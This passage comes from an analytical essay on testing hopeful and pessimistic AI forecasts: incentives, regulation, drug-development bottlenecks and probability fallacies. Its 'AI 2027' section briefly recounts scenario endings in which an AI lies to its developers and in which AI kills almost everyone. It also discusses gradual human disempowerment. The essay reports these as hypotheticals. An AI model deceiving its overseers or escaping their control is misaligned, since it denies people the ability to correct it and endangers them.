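| Restrict chips and chip-making equipment | The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and others, where much of the key technology comes from | They gain security, but their companies lose sales | China makes its own chips and buys others through third countries |
| Gain military superiority | The same governments, if AI companies cooperate | Yes, if the members trust one another with it | Adversaries race, steal the technology or threaten force before they fall behind |
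| Share the benefits widely | The coalition's governments and the companies that own the AI | They gain allies, at some cost | Some countries bargain with both sides |
| Give up competing | The rulers of adversary countries | Their people might, but the rulers could lose power | Rivals at home may call it surrender |

Governments have already taken the step in the top row, at least in part, but they have incentives both for and against it. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips there if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

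The bottom row is the weakest. Amodei argues that an isolated ruler facing a stronger opponent does better by accepting the benefits. That would persuade a ruler who cared mostly about national prosperity, but the coalition also exists to promote democracy, so an autocrat would be making a deal with governments that want autocracy to end. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, rebels overthrew him with the help of NATO air strikes. A supporter of the strategy can cite Gaddafi's decision as proof that such deals happen, but any ruler considering one now also knows that he was later overthrown.

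The strategy is also in tension with Amodei's recent proposals. In 2024 he wanted the coalition to build AI quickly to gain an advantage. Johnson reports that when Anthropic announced its delay in November 2026, it also urged the federal government to pause AI training. The two ideas are compatible if the democracies have a long lead and can give up some of it for safety. If the lead is only a few months, a long pause could eliminate it, so anyone who relies on both ideas needs to estimate the lead.

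### The hopeful ending of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings, which split after a leading American company finds signs that its most advanced AI is misaligned. In the "race" ending, a committee of company leaders and officials continues development, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee slows development, discovers that the AI has been lying, shuts it down and builds safer successors. The president uses emergency powers to move rival companies' computing power to the leading company, and the United States and China later make a deal.

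The ending is stronger than most optimistic stories in one respect, because it names who acts at nearly every step. Their incentives are more doubtful:

- The committee can slow down, but its members fear that China will overtake them. The same people make the opposite choice in the other ending.
- The president might gain a safer national lead from combining the companies' computing power. The other companies would lose their businesses, and they have lawyers, investors and friends in Congress.
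- China's leaders may want a deal if they're behind, but they have to trust checks on AI that they can't easily inspect.
- The committee ends up in control of enormously powerful AI. Its members have little selfish reason to share that power, so the outcome depends on their restraint.

The slowdown ending is a what-if scenario, though readers sometimes cite it as a forecast by people otherwise known for their pessimism. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would probably happen next, and added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful way that things could go. They describe it as their best guess at how people could muddle through with some luck. They say that it is not a plan they think anyone should aim for, that they don't endorse many of the actions in it, and that its assumptions about alignment are optimistic. Printing the two endings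 side by side doesn't make them equally likely.

### The regulator that these scenarios need

Somebody has to impose the penalty in the payoff table. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion in its policy, writing that third-party oversight of all the leading developers is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations. If a scenario depends on an American regulator of this kind, readers can compare it with what Congress is considering.

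Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As of 4 December 2026, none of them was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would change the incentive to race:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so companies could still compete by doing less on safety, up to the point where the government stepped in.
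- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That would make a hasty release less rewarding, although a company might still race to train the model and use it internally.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow, which comes closest to a penalty for racing.

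Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028, whereas the crisis in *AI 2027* reaches its turning point within weeks. An author whose scenario needs a regulator by a certain date must therefore allow time for Congress to pass a bill, the president to sign it and the department to hire people who understand the technology. Each step depends on different people, some of whom would prefer that it not happen.

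An American law also can't bind a company that works only in China. If A in the payoff table is American and B is Chinese, a penalty on A alone would leave B free to race. The proposals could still help, because a government that can check and restrain its own companies has something to offer in a negotiation. But the negotiation would be a further step, and China's leaders would have to want it.

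### Pessimists leave people out too

Some pessimistic scenarios fail the same checks. In the "gradual disempowerment" that Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, companies and governments hand over more and more work and decisions to AI until people have little influence over the economy, culture or the state and can't get it back. This happens without any AI suddenly seizing control. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario from the same year, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses.

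Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in these scenarios hardly react. He reads both accounts as including feedback that makes the problem worse but none that limits it. He thinks the scenarios are therefore unlikely to unfold as described, since disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance. Luddite textile workers in England broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win limits on the use of AI.

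Jedlička also expects responses to differ between countries. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers might soften the effects of job losses, while China's government can control both the technology and what people say about it. People may also act long before AI becomes as powerful as the scenarios assume. He uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, and points out that it could prevent the technology they expected. If enough people believe a forecast of disaster, their response can keep it from coming true.

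But the claim that people will resist needs the same check as the claim that companies will be careful. Someone has to organise the resistance, and each person gains by letting others take the risks. A strike works because an employer needs the workers, so it would lose much of its force if AI could do their jobs. Governments and companies would also respond. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and his colleagues briefly consider a revolt and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Jedlička's own examples are better evidence that resistance happens than that it works, and he grants that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing Riots was often short-lived.

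The critique makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it is much less useful for predicting the eventual outcome, since resistance could lead to better rules or to repression that speeds up the loss of influence. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt, and he does not offer a full method for building better scenarios. He also gives no probabilities, so his paper can't show that a good future is likely. Optimists who cite it should consider that the same resistance could delay the medicines, the robots and the rest of the good scenario.

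### "Incentives can change"

An optimist could reply that this treats incentives as fixed, when people change them all the time. Amodei makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and rejects the idea that it is fixed like the odds in a roll of dice.

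People and organisations with little reason to act can be given one. For years, drug companies had little reason to supply poor countries with vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death in young children. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise the vaccines if companies would supply them at a low price. This gave companies a reason to expand production for those countries.

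The donors, though, had their own means and reasons to act: aid budgets, voters or founders who cared about children's health, and a product that was already close to ready. Anyone proposing a scenario that relies on new incentives should say who will create them, and then ask the four questions about that actor too. If a law would make companies careful, who will pass it? If public pressure would make politicians pass it, who will organise that pressure, and how will the companies respond?

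These questions can stop at somebody who already has the power to act and a reason to do so, as the vaccine donors had. If they lead only to "governments will realise" or "humanity will come together", the claim still depends on another condition.

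## Checking the steps from AI capability to human benefit

Even when every actor in a hopeful scenario has a reason to act, some steps take years. A stronger AI model does certain tasks better, but people benefit only when that changes something in their lives, such as whether they recover from an illness. Amodei accepts this difference between capability and benefit. In an August 2026 comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that AI companies, including Anthropic, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises".

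In medicine, a benefit usually takes nine steps:

| Step | What has to happen | What mostly sets the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Researchers find something in the body, usually a protein, that a drug could act on | How well they understand the disease |
| Candidate drug | They find or design a molecule that acts on the target | Design and laboratory work |
| Laboratory and animal tests | The molecule works in cells and animals without obvious harm | How fast cells and animals grow and respond |
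| Human trials | Phase 1 mostly tests safety and dose, phase 2 looks for an effect, and phase 3 confirms it in more people | Recruiting patients and waiting for results |
| Approval | A regulator accepts the evidence | The quality of the evidence and the length of the review |
| Manufacture | A company makes enough of the drug to a consistent standard | Building and inspecting factories |
| Payment | Insurers, governments or patients agree to a price | Budgets and negotiation |
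| Uptake | Doctors diagnose the disease and prescribe the drug, and patients take it | Clinics, staff and trust |
| Fall in deaths | Enough people take the drug early enough to change the statistics | Every earlier step, and the course of the disease |

Announcements about AI in medicine mostly concern the top of this table. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company that Demis Hassabis founded within Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how drug-like molecules fit proteins, which is real progress on the second step. But MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) points out that where a molecule fits is only half of what chemists need to know to decide which ones to make. The other half is how tightly it will bind, which the new system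 also estimates. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* warns that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value because it is unclear whether a better score makes a model more useful in practice.

### Inventing a cure and ending a disease

Since the mid-2010s, doctors have had pills that cure hepatitis C, a viral infection that damages the liver, in more than 95% of the people who take them. Yet the World Health Organization's *Global Hepatitis Report 2024* estimated that 50 million people still had the infection in 2022 and that about 240,000 died of it that year. Only about a fifth of infected people had received the pills, and most of the others didn't know they were infected.

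Egypt shows that a country can close this gap. It had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C, so the government tested more than 60 million people and treated more than 4 million, mostly with cheap local versions of the drugs. The share of people infected fell from 10% to 0.38% in just over a decade. This required somebody to pay for and organise the tests, but no new discovery.

The last row of the table is a multiplication. The fall in deaths is the share of deaths from diseases the drug suits, times the share of those patients who get it, times the share of them it saves. Suppose a drug suits cancers that cause 30% of cancer deaths, half of the patients get it, and it saves 90% of them:

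0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.135

This drug would be one of the greatest in history, but it would reduce cancer deaths by only 13.5%. The 95% fall that Amodei considers possible would require new treatments for every type of cancer, and they would have to reach about 97.5% of patients and save 97.5% of those. He also has in mind a 95% fall in new cases, which curing existing patients would hardly affect. That would require preventive drugs, which take longer to test because researchers must wait to see who falls ill.

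### Amodei's argument about biology

Amodei borrows a question from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and extra pilots are little use when it has run out of planes. In the same way, he asks how much extra intelligence helps with a task before something else runs short. He lists five things that could:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has finished.
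- **Data.** Physicists can't choose between some theories without a bigger particle accelerator, however clever they are. Biologists have plenty of data but too little that isolates one effect from thousands of others.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
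- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation needs some energy.

Amodei thinks that the first three limits matter most in biological research and that human constraints matter more once trials begin. He expects the limits to be strict at first and to loosen over time, but not disappear, as AI finds ways round many of them. For example, tests on cells could replace some animal experiments.

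Amodei imagines AI as a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, directs laboratory robots or people to run them, and invents new ways of measuring things. He rejects the view, held by many biologists, that AI is just a tool for analysing data and so can't make poor data better.

From there he says that a few broad discoveries, such as gene editing with CRISPR and cheap genome sequencing, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. He gives several reasons to think that more intelligence would produce them ten times faster. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects were often small and unfashionable, so money wasn't the main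 obstacle. And many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

His basic prediction comes from that tenfold rate. He doubts that a hundredfold rate is possible, because some experiments must follow others and each takes a minimum time.

The CRISPR example is weak because it relies on hindsight. Bacteria have many odd features, and a clever researcher in 1990 would have had to guess which one would matter. The estimate holds up better than the example. If half of progress sped up tenfold and the other half continued as before, the overall rate would be 5.5 times the old one, which still gives 55 years of progress in ten.

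A bigger problem is the delay between a discovery and a treatment. In 2012, researchers showed that CRISPR could cut chosen stretches of DNA, but no regulator approved a medicine based on it until late 2023. If that delay stayed at 11 years, even a discovery made at the start of Amodei's decade would not become an approved treatment before the decade ended. His argument therefore depends on his claim about drug trials.

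### Why highly effective drugs need smaller trials

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need huge studies to weigh such a small benefit against the side effects. He expects powerful AI to produce drugs that work much better and therefore get through trials much faster.

The statistics support him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each of its two groups:

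n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who survive without the new drug and with it. Suppose half survive a year without it. If the drug raises that to 55%, each group needs about 1,560 patients, but if it raises it to 90%, each group needs only about 17.

A smaller trial isn't always much shorter. Researchers who want to know whether patients survive for five years have to wait five years or rely on an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that may mislead them. Seventeen patients are also too few to show much about safety. A trial needs about 3,000 people on the drug to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one in a thousand.

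The leukaemia drug imatinib is probably the best precedent for Amodei's view. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients on the higher doses. The first patient took the drug in June 1998, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in May 2001. The drug's strong effect made testing and approval much faster, but they still took nearly three years.

Amodei hopes for about one year from start to finish, and cites the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which he says were approved in nine months. At that point they had only emergency authorisation, and the first full US approval came in August 2021. The virus was also spreading so fast that Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people quickly reached the 170 cases used to judge whether the vaccine worked. A trial of a vaccine against a rarer or slower disease would have to run much longer. Amodei acknowledges a similar problem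 with anti-ageing drugs, and hopes that better models of human biology will shorten the wait.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four spent on discovery and early testing and six on human trials and approval. The table shows what happens when different parts speed up.

| Discovery (years) | Trials and approval (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
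| 4 | 6 | 10 | None |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 1.6 times |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 times |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3.4 | 2.9 times |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 7.1 times |

Making discovery ten times faster saves 3.6 years, and making it instant saves less than five months more. Shrivastav reports that Hassabis has argued AI could cut a decade of drug discovery work to a few weeks. Even if Hassabis is right, patients in this example would still wait about six years. They would get the drug sooner if trials were cut to one year and discovery took as long as it does now.

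Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share p of the total time becomes s times faster, and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

With p = 0.4 and s = 10, this gives 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6. Two people can agree that AI will make discovery ten times faster and still expect different overall speed-ups, 1.6 if they think trials will take six years and 7.1 if they think trials will take one. Imatinib's three years would give 2.9. Much of the argument between Amodei and his critics is a disagreement of this kind.

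The difference also affects how many times researchers can try. Amodei expects that a disease will take "a few tries". If each attempt takes 1.4 years, researchers can fit seven into a decade and learn from each before starting the next, but if each takes 6.4 years, they can complete only one.

According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors in a letter that its work can cut the time needed to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". If writing takes three months of a ten-year programme, removing it entirely makes the programme about 2.6% faster. Companies will gladly pay for that, but a reader who heard only "months to minutes" might imagine a much larger change.

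The law describes one drug at a time, but AI could also help by sending many more drugs into trials at once. If each had an 8% chance of success, 28 independent candidates would give a 90% chance that at least one worked, and testing them all at once would take no longer than testing one. But candidates for the same disease are often not independent, because they rely on the same theory of what causes it. Many Alzheimer's drugs aimed at the protein amyloid failed one after another, and adding more of them didn't help much. Trials also compete for patients, doctors and money.

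### What human trials show so far

That 8% is roughly the historical figure. The American biotechnology trade association BIO, in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), followed thousands of drug programmes through each stage:

| Stage | Share that moved on | Average time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | 52% | 2.3 |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 3.6 |
| Phase 3 | 58% | 3.3 |
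| Regulator's review | 91% | 1.3 |

Multiplying the shares gives about 8%, and adding the times gives 10.5 years, so the six years in the earlier example was optimistic. If trials and review take 10.5 years, making four years of discovery ten times faster would shorten the whole process by only a quarter.

Phase 2 is the biggest hurdle because that is usually when researchers find out whether acting on the target treats the disease. Even a perfectly designed molecule will fail at this stage if the target was wrong.

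AI-designed drugs have so far done best in phase 1. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 21 of 24 had passed phase 1, compared with about half of drugs in general. In phase 2, 4 of 10 had passed. That is a little better than the historical rate, but with only ten drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that few such drugs have reached trials, that they tend to do better in phase 1, and that the advantage may not last.

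We would expect this pattern if AI had become good at designing molecules but not yet at choosing targets. Raising the phase 1 rate alone to 21 in 24 would increase the overall chance of success from 8% to about 13%. Doubling the phase 2 rate instead would increase it to about 16%.

Individual drugs have had mixed results. Bilodeau describes how the company Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles, but the drug never got past an early trial. Insilico Medicine has had more success with a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, or scarring of the lungs. AI helped choose both the drug's target and its molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, which the company published in 2025, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by about 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each of those groups had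 fewer than 20 people, so the result is promising but far from conclusive.

The fastest case may be an asthma drug from Generate Biomedicines, which went from a concept in 2021 to phase 3 in December 2025. In BioSpace's *Generate Arrives on Nasdaq Ready To Finally Show the World AI-Powered Medicines*, the company's chief executive, Mike Nally, calls this one of the quickest timelines in the business. But the drug acts on a protein that an approved asthma medicine already targets, so Generate avoided most of the uncertainty about whether the target was right.

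In January 2025 Hassabis expected Isomorphic Labs to have a drug in trials by the end of that year, and a year later he changed the date to the end of 2026. On 17 November 2026 the company announced $5 billion of new funding and described its first drugs as still heading "towards clinical trials", with good results so far only from preclinical work (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The delay of a year or so is informative mainly because it happened before human trials, during the steps where AI should help most, though it doesn't mean that the drugs are bad.

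#### Proteins that bind

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports an advance at an even earlier stage. The company's general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, although specialised biology models usually do this work. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to all five targets, but specialised models had helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

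An 11% success rate is good for this purpose because a laboratory that tests 30 designs has a 97% chance of finding at least one that binds, and such tests are quick and cheap. Human trials have a similar overall success rate, about 8%, but each attempt takes years, so low odds are a much more serious bottleneck there than in the laboratory.

Binding is also only one requirement for a treatment. A useful drug has to bind tightly enough without affecting other proteins, survive in the body, reach the right tissue, and change the course of a disease. The designs are evidence about the candidate step in the chain, but they provide very little evidence about the seven steps after it.

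### What the doctors object to

Most of the experts who objected to Amodei's November 2026 forecast about four diseases were thinking of the later steps. The American cardiologist Eric Topol, in a response that Marcus collected, called cures within ten years impossible, as did the former German health minister Karl Lauterbach. Topol's objection is hard to attribute to hostility toward AI, since he wrote in the same post that he was very optimistic about what AI could do for health, and The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* describes him as a self-professed "superfan" of Hassabis.

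One commenter calculated that the 20 most recently approved drugs took a median of 10 years, and a mean of 14, to get from the first human test to approval. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, pointed out that a drug entering trials today would reach patients in the 2030s. Rod Wong, a doctor who calls himself an AI bull, expects timelines to become much shorter but listed steps that can't be skipped, including mouse experiments, manufacturing and meetings with the FDA.

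Amodei's reply, in effect, is that these averages come from drugs with weak effects. Imatinib supports this. The averages also include avoidable delays. According to The Cancer Letter, Anthony Letai, the director of the US National Cancer Institute, thinks that 150 days is too long to take to start a cancer trial, and that cancer centres should accept a little more risk. If a drug goes through three trials in a row, cutting each start to 30 days would save almost a year without any help from AI. But even if every new drug moved as fast as imatinib, there would be little time to spare, as the critics say. A drug for each major type of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would have to succeed early, and most patients would have to be taking it by 2036.

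Another objection is that too little biological data exists. Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote that "the map of biology is still largely a blank page". Rich Law estimated that data exist for less than 1% of biology, and expected AI to produce a few better drugs slightly faster. This objection seems strong against today's AI but weaker against the virtual biologist in Amodei's essay, which would run experiments to collect the missing data. Those experiments would still take laboratory time, and Ricks added that getting proof from randomised human trials takes longest.

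Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, relied on his company's experience. According to Shrivastav, Vertex assessed about 50 AI firms that analysed 10,000 compounds, and none independently produced a viable drug. An optimist can reply that those firms were using older AI and that "independently" is a demanding standard, since hardly anyone makes a drug alone. Still, Leiden was right to ask how many working drugs the firms produced.

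On the whole, the critics have a stronger case against the dated forecast than against the 2024 essay. Their evidence shows how long trials have taken, not the shortest time they could take, so it doesn't justify the word "impossible". Ricks's "not likely" is easier to defend. Kirchuk also considers a more modest outcome realistic, in which advanced cancer becomes a chronic illness that people live with, like HIV. That could prevent a great many deaths without eliminating cancer.

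### More code, but not many more users

Software is a good test of whether the benefits of AI arrive more easily outside drug development, which has unusually strict rules. AI is very good at writing software, and developers can usually release it without asking a regulator. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

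Amdahl's law can give a rough estimate of coding's share of the work behind a release. If coding became 2.8 times faster, releases rose by 30% and nothing else changed, that share was about 36%. The rest would be tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and fixing what breaks. This is only an illustration, because the 180% increase behind the 2.8 figure is the top of the range and measures activity rather than speed.

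Other explanations are possible. Each release might contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases wouldn't show. Some of the extra code might be for private use. Downloads could also lag behind releases because people take time to find new programs. But people have limited time to spend on software, and AI that writes code doesn't give them more. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of benefit, since an existing program might become much better without gaining users.

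The pattern resembles Wise's finding that forecasts about the effects of technology were less accurate than forecasts about the technology itself. It also suggests that regulation explains only part of the gap between capability and benefit, because even without a regulator, a large increase in output at one stage led to a much smaller one at the next.

### Signs that a bottleneck is dissolving

When a step is a bottleneck, work piles up in front of it. If AI companies announce more drug candidates every year while the number of approvals stays flat, the most likely explanation is that the slow step hasn't changed. Approvals lag by several years, so confirming this takes time. Funding is even weaker evidence than candidate counts that a bottleneck has eased. Jensen (2026) reports in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that Isomorphic received the two largest cash infusions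 in biotech in 2026, though it had yet to announce a human trial.

Better indicators measure the slow steps directly. The thresholds in the last column are invented, but a reader could check each of them.

| Bottleneck | Recent figure | Sign that it is dissolving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the right target | 29% of drugs pass phase 2 | AI-designed drugs pass at twice that rate, across at least 50 drugs |
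| Starting a trial | 150 days for cancer trials | Most start within 60 days |
| Completing trials and review | About ten years | Several new drugs a year take less than three |
| Reaching patients | About a fifth of people with hepatitis C had received the cure by 2022 | Most patients get a new cure within five years of its approval |
| Reducing deaths | Cancer death rates fall by about 2% a year | They fall by 5% or more for three years running |

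Death rates matter most, but they will change last, so the phase 2 success rate is probably the most useful of these measures for now. It could change within a few years, and a rise would show that AI had improved people's understanding of disease as well as the drug molecules.

Another check is to count back from the claim's deadline. For a drug to win approval by the end of 2036, trials must begin by the end of 2030 if trials and review take six years, or by the end of 2033 if they take three. At the average pace of the 2010s, trials would have had to begin by the middle of 2026.

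## Putting a probability on a conditional scenario

A reader who has checked each step of a scenario can combine the results into a rough probability for the whole. The medicines claim, about an AI-designed drug reaching clinics in poor countries by the end of 2036, comes down to about five steps. A company or funder takes suitable candidates into human trials, at least one of them succeeds, a factory makes it cheaply, somebody pays for it, and the clinics are able to use it. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of happening on time, given that the steps before it have happened. The chance of all five is then:

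0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Every step is likely, but the outcome has only one chance in three. Small differences in the inputs also change the result a lot. A probability of 0.7 at each step would give 0.17, and 0.9 would give 0.59. Few people can tell a 70% chance from an 80% chance when the decision is years away, so a range is more honest than a single figure. An estimate near 0.59 also needs a reason why this claim will do so much better than old forecasts about the effects of technology, of which 20% to 35% came true.

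There may be other ways to reach the same outcome. Suppose a university could bring a different medicine to the same clinics through five steps of its own, with the same odds. The outcome then fails only if both routes fail:

1 − (1 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.55

This assumes that the routes are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't change the odds of the other. They probably aren't, because both medicines need clinics that can diagnose the disease, and both may need the same donor. The more steps the routes share, the less the second one adds:

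| Steps that the two routes share | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.55 |
| One | 0.52 |
| Two | 0.49 |
| Three | 0.45 |
| Four | 0.39 |
| All five | 0.33 |

Many hopeful scenarios about AI depend on people keeping control of it, and this is their most doubtful step. If that step has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one of these scenarios comes true is at most 50%, however many there are.

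### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives the chance that all of them happen only if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. People often multiply separate estimates for each step instead. If five steps each have an 80% chance on their own, the chance that all five happen could be anything from 0% to 80%. It is 80% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and 0% if each step fails in a different fifth of the possible futures, because then at least one step always fails.

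Treating the steps as independent underestimates the chance that all of them succeed when their success depends on a common cause. Suppose there is a 75% chance that donors and health ministries cooperate well. If they do, each step has a 90% chance of success, and if they don't, each has a 50% chance. Each step considered alone still has an 80% chance, but the chance that all five succeed is 0.75 × 0.9⁵ + 0.25 × 0.5⁵, or about 45%, rather than the 33% calculated by assuming independence.

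Multiplying the separate probabilities of each step gives too high a result when one step makes another harder. A scenario might require the leading AI company to slow down for safety and also to keep its lead. If each has a 60% chance on its own, multiplying gives 36%. But if slowing down cuts the chance of keeping the lead to 40%, the chance of both is only 24%. Steps that compete for the same time or money often conflict in this way, and a writer who covers each step in a separate chapter can easily miss the conflict.

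### Why detailed stories feel likelier than they are

Adding a detail to a predicted event can't make the prediction more probable, because every future that contains both the event and the detail also contains the event. People often judge the more detailed prediction more probable anyway, a mistake the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked people to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Half of each group saw only the event, and the other half saw it with a possible cause. The table gives the average (geometric mean) estimates.

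| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Event alone | Event with cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | A California earthquake | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

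The 245 students had no particular training in statistics. The 115 forecasters were attending an international congress on forecasting. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. They still rated an invasion and a diplomatic break together as more than three times as probable as the break alone.

Other psychologists have argued that part of the effect comes from language, since "probable" can also mean something like "plausible". One of Tversky and Kahneman's tests avoided the word. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence appeared in 20 rolls. One option was RGRRR, and another was GRGRRR, which is the same sequence with a green in front, so it can never appear without the shorter one. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, presumably because it looked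 more like what a mostly green die would produce.

People are much less likely to judge two things together as more probable than one of them alone when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. When students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. That share fell to 25% when students were asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when they also had to say first how many of the 100 were over 55. Readers can do the same with a scenario by imagining 100 possible futures and estimating how many include the first step, then how many of those also include the second.

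*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay about these experiments, asks how many details the reader's favourite futurist adds to each prediction. The question is just as useful for pessimistic scenarios. Both endings of *AI 2027* contain many specific events, so the chance that either happens as written is close to zero, though something broadly similar could still be fairly likely.

Merely imagining an event may make it seem more probable. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season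 game, but the two groups predicted similar season records, so imagining an outcome doesn't always change expectations. Students who also had to explain the imagined event were no more affected than those who only imagined it.

Experts can make a similar mistake when they work through scenarios. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring political forecasts, described having specialists break down the possible futures of countries such as Canada into increasingly detailed stories. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then tended to add up to well over 100%, so at least some were too high. The open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were especially prone to this, perhaps because they could see how each story might come true.

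Collins writes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock's experts also almost always estimated odds by assuming their own view of the world was correct. This makes their estimate a conditional forecast without anyone noticing. Suppose an expert gives an outcome an 80% chance on that assumption, but the assumption has only a 60% chance of being correct. The expert should also estimate how likely the outcome is if the assumption is wrong. If that chance is 10%, the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%.

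### The multiple-stage fallacy

Breaking a claim into steps can also make it look far too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% for all six. By the time Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%. He went on to win the nomination. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this example to describe three errors:

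- People multiply the wrong probabilities. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so the later stages deserve higher figures.
- They treat a step as necessary when there is a way round it.
- They avoid figures close to 0 or 1, so a long enough list will make almost anything look unlikely. A sceptic therefore has a motive to list more steps.

The medicines claim illustrates the last error. If a reader splits one 80% step into two equally likely halves, each half should get about 89%, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. A reader who gives every step 80% out of habit would get 33% from five steps and 11% from ten, although the claim hasn't changed.

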